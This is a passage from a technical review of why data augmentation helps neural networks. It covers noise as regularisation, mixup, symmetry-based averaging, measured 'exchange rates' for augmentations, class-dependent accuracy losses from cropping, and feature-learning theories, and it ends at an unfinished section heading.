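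Whether a flatter line is better depends on how much data there is. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the labels contain random errors of variance 1. With four examples, the ordinary estimate of the slope has a mean squared error of 1/4 = 0.25, all of it from variance, the scatter between samples. Shrinking the estimate by 20% cuts the variance to 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16. It also makes the estimate too low by 0.2 on average, and this bias adds 0.2² = 0.04. The total error is 0.20, so the added noise helps. With 100 examples, the same calculation gives an error of 0.01 without the added noise and about 0.046 with it, so the noise does harm.

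### From linear models to smooth networks

The extension to neural networks comes from Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularisation is a family of penalties on a function's derivatives, with ridge regression as a simple member. For small noise, a smooth network's output on a noisy copy is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)·ε plus a curvature term. Here ∇f(x) is the input gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms in s²,

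(f(x) − y)² + s²‖∇f(x)‖² + s²(f(x) − y)·∇²f(x)

where ∇²f(x) is the sum of the second derivatives. The middle term penalises steepness. The last one is awkward because it can be negative without limit, so no program could safely minimise it on its own.

Bishop shows that the last term is negligible near the optimum. The best function differs from the average label at x by an amount of order s², so the last term, averaged over the labels, is of order s⁴. Only the gradient penalty remains. For a linear model the input gradient is w, so the result is again ridge regression. The argument assumes a flexible network, a large dataset and small noise.

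With cross-entropy loss, Bishop's formula amounts to a penalty on the steepness of the score, weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to one of two classes. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so noise flattens the function mostly where the network is undecided.

### Rotations, crops and the variance across copies

Developers more often rotate, crop or blur images than add noise to them. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, cover these cases with a model that has fixed features φ(x) and trains only the weights w on top. This is a kernel classifier, so called because its predictions depend on the inputs only through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs' features are. For squared error, the average loss over the transformed copies of an example splits exactly into two parts:

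(w·ψ(x) − y)² + the variance of w·φ(t(x)) across copies

where ψ(x) is the average of the copies' features. Suppose three rotated copies of a cow photograph score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, and the target is 1. The mean squared error is 0.18. The average score is 0.8, which contributes 0.04, and the variance contributes the other 0.14. For other smooth losses the split is approximate, and it requires transformations that change the features only modestly.

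Augmentation averages features across the augmented copies of an example and penalises differences between the model's outputs on them. Pixel noise flattens the learned function in every direction, whereas rotation flattens it only along the path that an image traces as it turns and can leave it as steep as before in other directions.

In a second result, Dao and colleagues model augmentation as a random walk that applies one transformation after another and sometimes jumps back to an original example. Under certain symmetry conditions, a nearest-neighbour classifier with unlimited data from this walk becomes a kernel classifier. Each original example counts towards its own label, with a weight that depends on how the transformations connect it to the new image, so labels in effect spread from the training examples to their neighbours.

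Dao and colleagues tested this split into averaging and a variance penalty on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using rotations, crops and blurs. Training on the two-part approximation gave predictions close to those from real augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with LeNet, which learns its own features, averaging alone gave nearly the same model as no augmentation, which suggests that most of the effect came from the variance penalty. These results are good evidence for the smoothing view, although LeNet is tiny by current standards and the theory does not hold exactly for deep networks.

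### Each augmentation has its own penalty

Most augmentations penalise some weights more than others, unlike ridge regression. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) derive the penalty for linear models with squared error in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*. If the augmented copies of each example average to the original, the penalty is n·wᵀCw, where C is the covariance of the copies around their originals, averaged over the training set. For noise of variance s², C is s² in every direction. For random masking, which sets each feature to zero with probability β and divides the surviving ones by 1 − β, the diagonal entry of C for each feature is β/(1 − β) times that feature's mean square.

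The difference matters when some features vary more than others. The table compares noise of variance 0.25 with masking at β = 0.2 for two uncorrelated features.

| Feature | Mean square | Share of weight kept with noise | Share kept with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Noise nearly eliminates the weak feature, while masking shrinks both equally. Lin and colleagues describe these effects as changes to the data's spectrum, the variances along its main directions. Training with an augmentation is approximately ridge regression on data with an altered spectrum, so they call the effect implicit spectral regularisation. Masking makes the spectrum flat, and cutout behaves much like masking.

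A flat spectrum can be a drawback when most of the useful information lies in a few high-variance directions, because noise favours those directions and masking does not. When features greatly outnumber examples, a model trained with masking spreads its fit over all the features, and the weights on the informative ones are much too small.

Weights that are too small hurt regression, where the task is to predict a number, far more than classification. In the one-input example, noise with s² = 99 shrinks the weight to a hundredth of its original value. A prediction that should be 2 becomes 0.02, and the squared error is almost as large as if the model always predicted zero. But a classifier that uses only the sign of the output gives the same answers as before.

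With many features, classification depends on a ratio. Lin and colleagues define survival as the weight that remains on the one informative feature and contamination as the combined weight on the rest, both scaled by how much the features vary. For Gaussian inputs without label noise, the error rate is

½ − (1/π)·arctan(survival/contamination)

A ratio of 10 gives an error of about 3%, and shrinking both quantities a hundredfold leaves the error unchanged. The paper proves that, for data whose variances fall off geometrically, classification error tends to zero as first the noise and then the number of examples grows without limit. In the same limit, regression error tends to that of a model that always predicts zero.

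Augmentations that shift the data on average also affect regression more than classification. For example, doubling every training input halves the learned weights, so a regression model predicts half the correct value on unscaled inputs, while a classifier still assigns the same labels.

These proofs concern linear models, and augmentation may add less bias in other models. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) studies networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained output layer. Augmentation reduced the variance, and the bias barely rose until the augmentation was unrealistically strong. The paper's explanation is that such a model already has substantial bias, because its random features differ from the ones that generated the labels, and augmentation adds little to it.

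### Mixup as training on a neighbourhood

One way to understand mixup is as vicinal risk minimisation, which replaces each training example with a neighbourhood and trains on points drawn from it. For pixel noise the neighbourhood is a round cloud, while for mixup it is the set of line segments joining the example to all the others. A point on one of these segments, such as a blend of a cow and a camel, resembles no real photograph, so mixup cannot work by supplying realistic examples.

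Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, show that mixup is equivalent to moving every example towards the average of the training set and then adding a particular kind of noise. They treat each blend as a disturbed copy of whichever image has the larger share. If the mixing ratio is uniform between 0 and 1, the larger share averages 0.75, so each image moves a quarter of the way to the average image. Its label moves by the same fraction, so in a balanced set of cows and camels, "1.0 cow" becomes "0.875 cow". This change to the labels is known as label smoothing, an established technique for making networks less overconfident.

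The noise that mixup adds changes inputs and labels together. If blending moves an image of a cow towards the camels, its label moves too, so the network's output should also change. For squared error, mixup penalises the difference between the input gradient and a slope estimated from how inputs and labels vary together in the data. This pulls the function towards a linear trend, whereas pixel noise pulls it towards being flat. Mixup therefore has no effect on linear least-squares regression. A linear model's error on a blend is the same blend of its errors on the two originals, so the weights that fit the originals best also fit the blends best.

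Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derive similar penalties on the first and second derivatives. They also prove that, for logistic regression, an approximation to the mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation to the loss under small adversarial changes to the inputs. Reducing the approximate mixup loss therefore limits the approximate adversarial loss, which helps explain why networks trained with mixup resist simple attacks.

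Both papers rely on approximations for small disturbances, but mixup can blend in half of another image, which is a large disturbance. Carratino and colleagues nevertheless found that LeNet on CIFAR-10 performed about as well with their approximate loss as with real mixup, after they dropped a second-derivative term that made training unstable. Their theory also implies that one should move test images towards the average image and then scale the outputs back. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this barely changed accuracy (77.66% to 77.80%), but it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.1% to 2.8%. This result supports the account because the researchers derived the correction before testing it.

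Mixup can also cause overfitting. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes experiments in which test performance began to decline after very long training. It cites the explanation that blended labels are partly wrong, and that networks learn the clean features first and fit the label errors later.

### Perfect fits can still differ in smoothness

Even if augmentation penalises complicated functions, networks trained with it can still reach 100% training accuracy, as the small Inception did with random crops. The penalty concerns how a function behaves around the training points, and a function can pass through every point and still be smooth nearby. Zhang, Deng and colleagues likewise found small training errors both with and without mixup, so the gain in test accuracy came from a smaller generalisation gap.

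Even an arbitrarily weak augmentation can determine which perfect fit to the training data a model reaches. Lin and colleagues show that when features outnumber examples, reducing the masking probability towards zero leads to the perfect fit with the smallest masking penalty, rather than to the ordinary least-squares solution.

In the previous section's cow example, weights of (1, 2) on the core feature and the background gave a cow on grass a score of 5 and a cow on sand a score of −3. If the target scores are 5 for cows and −5 for camels, very weak pixel noise leads to the same weights. Very weak masking instead penalises w₁² + 4w₂², because the background feature has a mean square of 4, and the solution becomes (2.5, 1.25). A cow on sand then scores 0, which is on the decision boundary instead of on the camel side. If the developer also doubled the masking penalty on the background, the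 weights would be about (3.3, 0.8), and a cow on sand would score about 1.7 and be classified correctly.

This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result that masking uninformative features more heavily than informative ones reduces bias. It also means that smoothness alone is not enough to remove a shortcut, since the model still relied on the grass after pixel noise had made the function as flat as the data allowed.

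### The dispute over whether augmentation is a regulariser

In a 1995 technical report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop compared noise with explicit penalties and recommended the penalties for most applications. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, argue nearly the opposite. They reserve "explicit regularisation" for techniques designed solely to limit a model's effective capacity, such as weight decay and dropout. They argue that augmentation does not reduce capacity, and that it improves performance by using what people know about images.

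They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, keeping the other training settings from the original papers where available. Light augmentation used flips and small shifts, and the heavier version added rotations, scaling, shearing and changes in brightness and contrast. The table gives the average relative improvement over networks trained with neither augmentation nor explicit regularisation.

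| Augmentation | No weight decay or dropout | Weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 3.02% |
| Light | 8.46% | 7.88% |
| Heavier | 8.68% | 7.92% |

Augmentation clearly helped more than weight decay and dropout. The evidence that augmentation works better without them is weak, because the differences of under one point are small compared with the variation between networks and datasets. Removing weight decay and dropout from the original recipes raised accuracy in four of eight cases. In the ImageNet runs from the previous section, adding them to augmentation raised accuracy by almost five points. Networks with explicit regularisation did lose more accuracy when Hernández-García and König cut the training data, possibly because the original developers had tuned that regularisation for the full datasets.

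The argument about capacity is less convincing. A network trained with augmentation can still represent every function it could before, but so can a network trained with weight decay, which penalises some functions more than others without ruling any out. In linear regression, augmenting with Gaussian noise and adding a ridge penalty produce the same weights, so it makes little sense to say that only one of them regularises. Hernández-García and König acknowledge the equivalence and reply that more sophisticated augmentations should do better than noise. This is plausible, because a rotation penalty uses human knowledge of which changes are irrelevant and weight decay does not.

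The effect of augmentation also depends on whether the augmented copies are fixed before training or generated afresh throughout it. Lin and colleagues fitted linear regressions with 128 features, where test error under ordinary least squares peaks sharply at about 128 training examples. When they made k fixed augmented copies of each example before training, the peak moved to about 128/k examples, as if the copies were extra data. When they generated fresh copies throughout training, the peak disappeared, as it does under a ridge penalty.

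### Transformations too large for the expansion

Bishop's expansion assumes small changes to the input, so it is of little use for large crops or strong colour changes. Even a one-pixel shift can be too large a change, since it reverses every pixel in a fine black-and-white checkerboard. Some later results avoid this assumption. The formula of Lin and colleagues holds for augmentation of any strength, but only for linear models with squared error. For networks with a fixed random first layer, *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) proves that, as the number of noisy copies grows, training on them approaches training without noise but with a weighted ridge penalty and a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit).

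Dao and colleagues tested this view directly in LeNet, a network that learns its features. They replaced the rotated copies of each image with the average of the copies' features plus a penalty, and tried this at different depths in the network. At a later layer, it kept 92% of the accuracy gain from augmentation and saved 30% of the computation. At the input, the method reduces to tangent propagation, an older technique that penalises the output's response to very small rotations. There, it sometimes gave almost no gain, so smoothness around the original pixels was a poor substitute for training on rotated images.

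Some evidence suggests that augmentation makes deep networks smoother overall. Lin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which augmentation reduced a network's "rugosity", or roughness. Those experiments did not establish whether lower roughness was the reason for better performance on new data.

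## The view that augmentation supplies symmetries and stands in for more data

According to the symmetry view, smoothness around the original pixels could not replace rotated images in LeNet because the rotated images are useful examples in their own right. A developer who mirrors a photograph of a cow adds information that the labels do not contain, namely that left and right do not matter for recognising cows. Each mirrored photograph then partly substitutes for a new one. If so, it should be possible to measure how many new photographs an augmentation replaces, and that number should fall when the assumed symmetry is false.

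### Averaging over transformed copies

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) express this idea mathematically in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*. They start with a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all rotations. The orbit of an image is the set of all images the group can turn it into. For mirroring, the orbit consists of the original image and its mirror image.

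Their main assumption, exact invariance, is that transformed examples have the same distribution as the originals, so a given cow is as likely to appear facing left as facing right. This is stricter than requiring the label to stay correct. Turning a picture of a cow upside down preserves the label but changes the distribution, because few photographs show upside-down cows.

Take any number f(x) that depends on an image, such as the loss or one entry of the gradient, and average it over the orbit:

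f̄(x) = E_g[ f(gx) ]

Here g is a random member of the group. Under exact invariance, f(gX) has the same mean as f(X) for every g, so the average f̄(X) has that mean too. The variance splits into two parts:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E_X[ Var_g f(gX) ]

The last term is the variation among copies of the same image, and averaging removes it.

For mirroring, suppose f has a variance of 1 and its values on a photograph and its mirror image have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the two has a variance of

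¼ × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

so averaging removes a quarter of the variance. A second, unrelated photograph would have removed half. For estimating the mean of f, a photograph plus its mirror image is therefore worth 1/0.75, or about 1.33 photographs. Further copies add less and less. With k copies, all correlated at 0.5, the remaining variance is 0.5 + 0.5/k, so even unlimited copies of one photograph are worth only two photographs.

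The gain depends on how much f varies within an orbit. If a network already gives the same output for a photograph and its mirror image, the correlation is 1 and mirroring adds nothing. The same calculation applied to the gradient shows that augmentation makes training depend less on which examples are in the sample. Chen and colleagues derive the resulting reduction in the variance of the learned parameters.

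In one simulation, the task was to estimate the means of 100 noisy numbers whose distribution stays the same when the list is reversed, a crude model of a symmetrical face. Augmentation halved the mean squared error because it averages each number with an independent one in the mirrored position. In a small two-layer network whose inputs could shift round in a circle, the gain was much larger, a factor of roughly half the number of inputs. That calculation assumes a quadratic activation function and far more examples than parameters, so it is a poor guide to the size of the gain in modern networks.

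Chen and colleagues also prove that orbit averaging never increases the Rademacher complexity of the losses, but the proof doesn't give the size of any reduction. For the networks of Zhang and colleagues, where this complexity was close to its maximum, a small reduction would still not give a useful guarantee of generalisation.

Crops fall outside the group framework because cropping is irreversible, but the variance reduction still applies. Pixel noise does not fit the framework at all, because noisy photographs never have the same distribution as clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore regard training with noise as a fundamentally different technique, whose benefit comes from smoothing.

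### The cost of an approximate symmetry

Few symmetries of photographs are exact. Even mirroring reverses any writing in the background. When the transformed images have a different distribution from the originals, averaging still removes variance but can also introduce bias by shifting the mean. Chen and colleagues prove that this shift is at most the average Wasserstein distance between f(gX) and f(X), which is the average distance that values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

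In the mirroring example, suppose f is 0.2 higher on average for mirrored photographs than for originals. Averaging each pair then raises the mean by 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error. With n photographs, the error is 1/n without mirroring and 0.75/n + 0.01 with it. At 10 photographs mirroring reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.085, at 25 it makes no difference, and at 100 it raises the error from 0.01 to 0.0175. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so an imperfect augmentation should help when the dataset is small and harm once it is large enough.

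### How many images an augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured this in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*. They used CINIC-10, which has small photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but nearly 200,000 training images. They first measured the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained without augmentation on subsets of increasing size. Then they trained with an augmentation on 48,000 images and looked up how many unaugmented images would have given the same accuracy. Dividing that number by 48,000 gives the exchange rate. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the augmented networks did not gain from longer training.

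| Augmentation | One altered copy replaces each image | Two fixed copies | Fresh copy on every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips, half the time | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| Vertical flips, half the time | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Random crops | 0.98 | 1.90 | 2.59 |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 0.99 | 1.93 | 3.79 |
| TrivialAugment (one random operation from a list) | 0.72 | 0.96 | 2.12 |
| Colour jitter | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
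| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Flips and crops together made 48,000 images as useful as about 182,000. Blur made them only as useful as about 36,000, although blurring an image doesn't change its correct label.

The first column shows how close each symmetry is to exact, because the altered images there replace the originals instead of adding to them. Flipping every image gave an even clearer test. A training set of mirrored images was worth 96% of the original set, whereas a set of upside-down images was worth 5%, or about 2,400 images. Yet adding the upside-down copies to the originals gave a rate of 1.30, so at this dataset size even a badly broken symmetry helped more than it hurt.

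The benefit of augmentation also changed with dataset size, much as the bias calculation suggests. TrivialAugment combined with flips and crops helped most at around 50,000 images, but its benefit shrank fastest as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips helped less, but a fitted curve, extrapolated well beyond the available data, suggests that their benefit lasts up to about 350,000 images.

When the test images also came from CINIC-10, no augmentation in the study made two fixed copies worth more than two images. This fits the averaging account, in which positively correlated copies can never be worth more than the same number of new images. This limit did not hold on other test sets. On CIFAR-10, whose makers processed the images slightly differently, two copies from RandAugment were worth 2.29 images, and replacing every training image with a single blurred copy gave a rate of 1.52. On a version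 of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar damage, the fitted curves imply that no quantity of ordinary images could match most of the stronger augmentations, though flips and crops together had a rate of only 0.25 there. The view that augmentation stands in for more data of the same kind cannot explain rates like these, which depend on how the test images differ from the training images.

Geiping and colleagues also compared augmentation with networks that have flip invariance built in. They built these networks in three ways, the simplest of which averages the predictions for an image and its mirror image. If augmentation helped only by supplying the symmetry, the invariant networks should have done at least as well. But they did worse on small and medium datasets and caught up only on large ones.

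Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness. Fresh copies keep the gradient noisy late in training, and the network ends up in a flatter region of the loss, where its parameters can change further before the loss rises. On CIFAR-10, the parameters could move a distance of 11.4 before the loss reached 1.0 without augmentation, 16.3 with fresh flips and crops, and 10.1 with four fixed copies of each image. But four fixed copies still gave much of the benefit on CINIC-10, with an exchange rate of 2.94 compared with 3.79 for fresh copies, so flatness probably accounts for only part of it.

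A further experiment found that an augmentation can help even when it does not correspond to any symmetry of the data, which the symmetry view does not easily explain. The researchers took one image from each CIFAR-10 class and made a dataset of rotations of these ten images, where the task was to identify the original image. Rotating an image never produces a crop or a mirror image of it, so crops and flips add examples that could not occur in this dataset. Both still improved accuracy, crops by a large amount.

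### Affinity and diversity

*Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures for predicting whether an augmentation will help. Both depend on the network as well as the images.

Affinity measures how familiar the altered images are to a network that trained without them. It is the network's accuracy on altered validation images minus its accuracy on unaltered ones. If a network scores 90% on ordinary photographs and 70% on rotated ones, rotation has an affinity of −20 points. Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation. More varied copies are harder to fit, so the loss is higher.

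Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither predicted test accuracy by itself. Among augmentations with similar affinity, the more diverse ones generally did better, as did those with higher affinity among augmentations of similar diversity. Augmentations with low affinity could still improve accuracy. Rotating half the images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points and still raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 2 points over a baseline of 89.7%, as did blanking out 16-pixel squares.

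The two measures roughly correspond to Chen and colleagues' bias and variance, but they are cruder. Affinity can be low because an augmented image no longer matches its label, or only because the network was not trained on, for example, rotated images. Only the first is a reason to avoid the augmentation. Diversity would be highest for an augmentation that erased every image, since training could not then reduce the loss. Measuring diversity also takes a full training run, as much work as finding the test accuracy, so it is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

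The study also applied each augmentation once, before training, so that the number of distinct images stayed the same. Almost every augmentation then lowered accuracy, and the few gains, all from crops, were within the margin of error. This agrees with the first column of the exchange rates, where every value is below 1. Augmentation helped by increasing the number of distinct images, and an altered image was rarely better than the original it replaced.

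Later training on unaltered images can undo the bias from a poor augmentation. Turning every CIFAR-10 image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50 percentage points, but using upside-down images for only the first third of training and ordinary ones afterwards gave a final accuracy above the baseline. The network had not seen the ordinary images before the switch, so it had in effect trained on two versions of each image.

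Bouyahia and colleagues derived a bound on the generalisation gap in February 2026 that separates similar quantities. It extends an earlier result for losses between 0 and 1, in which the expected gap is at most

√( I / 2m )

where m is the number of training examples and I is the mutual information between the training set and the trained parameters. Mutual information measures how much one can learn about either from the other. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 units of information, the gap is at most 0.1. Reducing the information to 250 units halves the limit.

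With augmentation, the bound has three terms. The first is the difference between the original and augmented distributions, which plays much the same role as affinity. The second is the information the parameters retain about the original examples, which strong augmentation can reduce. The third measures how sensitive the result is to the particular transformations drawn during training, and has no counterpart in the other two accounts. Bouyahia and colleagues relate all three to the "group diameter", the furthest any transformation can move an image in pixel space. A small diameter keeps the distributions close but lets the network retain more about each example, while a large one does the opposite. In tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with small rotations and shifts, the bound followed changes in the actual gap.

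The diameter is a poor guide for some of the most useful augmentations. Mirroring a photograph changes almost every pixel, so mirroring has a large diameter, yet in the CINIC-10 experiment a training set of mirrored images was worth 96% of the original. Blur usually changes the pixels less but did much more harm. The symmetry depends on whether the altered image is likely, and pixel distance puts only an upper limit on how unlikely it can be.

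### Invariance that holds only near the training data

Augmentation averages the loss only over transformed copies of the training images, so it does not determine what the network does with an image unlike any of those copies.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that slightly shifting or rescaling an image can drastically change a network's prediction. This was surprising because convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, which should make position unimportant, and because the usual training recipes include shifted and rescaled copies of the training images.

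They trace part of the failure to the architecture. Convolutional networks shrink the image from layer to layer by keeping only some of the values, often too few to represent fine detail. If a layer keeps every second pixel of a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes, the result may be solid black, and shifting the pattern by one pixel then turns it solid white. The sampling theorem of signal processing states how closely spaced the samples must be to avoid this, but common architectures do not follow it.

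According to Azulay and Weiss, augmentation doesn't fix the problem, because the networks learn to ignore shifts only for images very similar to typical training images. A network might label a cow in a meadow correctly wherever it stands in the frame, but change its answer about a cow on a beach when the camera moves slightly. This limits the symmetry view considerably, since a symmetry the network had really learned would apply to both cows. It also affects how to read the exchange rates from CINIC-10, which were measured on test images from the same source as the training images, where learned invariance should work best.

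### Classes that lose accuracy

Random crops help a great deal on average, but a crop of a car may contain only a wheel. The label "car" is then incomplete at best, and it may be wrong in ImageNet, which has a separate class for car wheels.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured how cropping affects accuracy on individual ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks with minimum crop sizes ranging from the whole image down to the usual 8% of it, and averaged the results of 20 networks at each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

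For 4.5% of the 1,000 classes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, it did so for 2.6%. If cropping made no difference to any class, chance alone could produce up to 5% at the first level and 1% at the second, so the 99% result is more convincing. Fewer classes were affected in newer architectures. At 95% confidence, the figure was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. The harm can also carry over to other tasks. When the researchers reused the ResNet-50's features to identify plants and animals, cropping during the original training had lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

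Their explanation is that the same crop preserves the label for some classes and destroys it for others. They tested six trained networks on crops of different sizes. Averaged over all classes, accuracy held up until the crop kept less than about 30% of the image. Some classes remained recognisable from only 8% of the image, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. They also prove that if a transformation changes the true label but training keeps the old one, any network that fits the training data perfectly must be wrong on some transformed images.

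Changed labels cannot fully explain the lost accuracy. Weight decay does not alter the images, yet in the same statistical test it failed to help 30.3% of classes for the ResNet-50. The theorem also concerns transformed images, whereas the accuracy was lost on ordinary test images. When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that had lost accuracy, those classes still lost accuracy at about the same rate.

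*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the problem to ImageNet's labels. Each image has one official label, but many images contain several objects and some classes are nearly synonymous. The researchers rescored the networks using later labels that list every answer human annotators accepted. Across the 50 classes that cropping had hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5% to 1%. Some of this change was inevitable because those classes were chosen for their large drops under the old labels. The number of classes that lost more than 4%, which is a fairer comparison, fell from 83 to 37. Under the new labels, no class lost more than 11%, and accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping.

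That still leaves 37 classes with a real loss. The researchers examined which mistakes had become more common in the most affected classes, excluding animals because their labels are less reliable. About 16% of the confusions were between practically identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", where the error means little. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together. For example, an academic gown usually comes with a mortarboard, and a crop can cut out the gown, so the network learns to call a mortarboard an academic gown. Similar objects, such as frying pans and woks, accounted for 53%, and unrelated ones, such as bath towels and pillows, accounted for the remaining 10%.

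These confusions also explain why the earlier remedy failed. Training on crops of cars leads the network to label wheels as cars. The errors appear in the wheel class, but removing crops from that class does not change the car crops that cause them. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that the network had begun to predict too often under strong cropping, such as "car", and used milder crops for those. The table gives the accuracy of each policy, with the affected classes defined by the original labels.

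| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops as small as 8% of the image, all classes | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Crops no smaller than 60%, all classes | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for classes that lost accuracy | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder crops for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The targeted policy recovered 2.4 points on the affected classes, a little under half of what milder cropping everywhere would recover, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Leaving the affected classes uncropped lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. The researchers chose the policy and measured its effect on the same validation images, so the gain on new images may be smaller. A vision transformer improved by about 3 points on its affected classes when they changed the cropping for only ten classes.

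Other augmentations have similar effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that colour changes tend to increase confusion between classes that differ mainly in colour or texture, and that mixup tends to increase it between related classes in the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the problem in methods that blend images and proposes searching for the one with the least class bias. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method based on a two-player game, and reports that on five datasets the method limited how much augmentation widened the range of accuracy across classes.

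## The view that augmentation changes which features are learned

According to the third view, augmentation makes some features harder to use and others more common, which changes what the network has learned by the time it fits the training set. For example, when a random crop cuts out the academic gown and leaves the mortarboard, the network learns a different feature for the class "academic gown". Under this view, the effect of augmentation is usually better than in this example.

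Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, explain the view with photographs of cows. They classify features by whether they are accurate and by how easy they are to learn, meaning how much they contribute to the gradient. If most of the cows in a collection face right, the look of a right-facing cow is accurate and easy to learn. The look of a left-facing cow is just as accurate but hard to learn, because few photographs contain it. Grass is an inaccurate feature but easy to learn, and so is any strong noise in a single photograph. An ordinarily trained network learns the easy features and memorises the photographs that can't be classified by those features. Mirroring the photographs makes the two directions equally common. Blurring removes the fine texture of the grass, but the developer would also have to alter the colours, because blurred grass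 is still green.

### A race between rare features and noise

Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for simplified images. Each image consists of several patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch contains one of K features, which the paper calls views, and the sign of the view gives the label. Another contains strong random noise that differs from image to image. The remaining patches contain faint traces of views pointing to the wrong class. A two-layer network applies the same filters to every patch and adds the results.

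Such a network can fit an example by responding either to its view or to its noise. Early in training, and leaving out constants, a filter's response g to a view and its response h to the noise in one example grow at the rates

g′ = ρ·g^(q−1)

h′ = (r²/n)·h^(q−1)

Here n is the number of examples, ρ is the share of them that contain the view, r is the length of the noise vector compared with the view, and q, which is at least 3, describes the curve of the activation function. The noise also has a head start, because a random filter responds r times as strongly to a vector r times as long. Solving the two equations shows that the network learns the view first if

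n·ρ > r^q

The left side is the number of examples that contain the view. Suppose q is 3 and the noise is three times as long as the view, so the threshold is 27. In a training set with 980 right-facing animals and 20 left-facing ones, the network learns the right-facing view and fits the 20 left-facing photographs using their noise. Adding a mirrored copy of every photograph gives 1,000 of each, well above the threshold, so the network learns both views.

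Duplicating the 20 left-facing photographs fifty times would not have the same effect, because it would also repeat their noise. Mirroring rearranges the noise, and the proof shows that the network treats the rearranged noise much like fresh noise. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) similarly compares repeating examples whose features are slow to learn with generating new images of them. Both strengthen the features equally, but repeating an example k times makes the network learn its noise k times as strongly.

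Without augmentation, the network studied by Shen and colleagues reaches perfect training accuracy but misclassifies about half of the test examples with rare views, which is no better than guessing. Augmentation brings its test error close to zero. In the paper's example, the common view appears in half of the data, so the overall error without augmentation is at least about 25%.

The theorems require each patch to contain far more numbers than there are training examples. Taken literally, this requirement would allow about 95 training examples and two views in the paper's example with a million numbers per patch. The theorems also assume that the augmentation turns each view exactly into the others, that the network has few filters, and that it trains on the whole dataset at every step. The result applies only to the moment when the network first fits every training example by a fixed margin.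 Shen and colleagues say that longer training might still teach the network the rare views, though they expect the gradient to be small by then.

They extend the argument to spurious features without a full proof. Grass behaves like noise that appears in many examples, and training pushes the network to learn it in proportion to the difference between the fraction of cows and the fraction of camels that stand on grass. This push is strong in the invented dataset of cows and camels, and an augmentation that hides the grass in some copies of the images weakens it.

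*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) uses a similar model to study augmentations that remove or replace patches. In this model, ordinary training learns only the common features. Cutout also learns rare ones, because it sometimes removes the patch with strong noise but keeps the one with the feature, so the network has to use the feature. Blanking three of eight patches at random does this in about 27% of copies (15 of 56 combinations).

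CutMix fills the gap with the same region of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to area. In the model, a network trained with CutMix learns even the rarest features, but it does so by responding almost equally to every patch, including the noise. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) also proves, for a model in which each class has two features, that partly removing one of them at random leads the network to learn both.

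### Moving a spurious feature by two pixels

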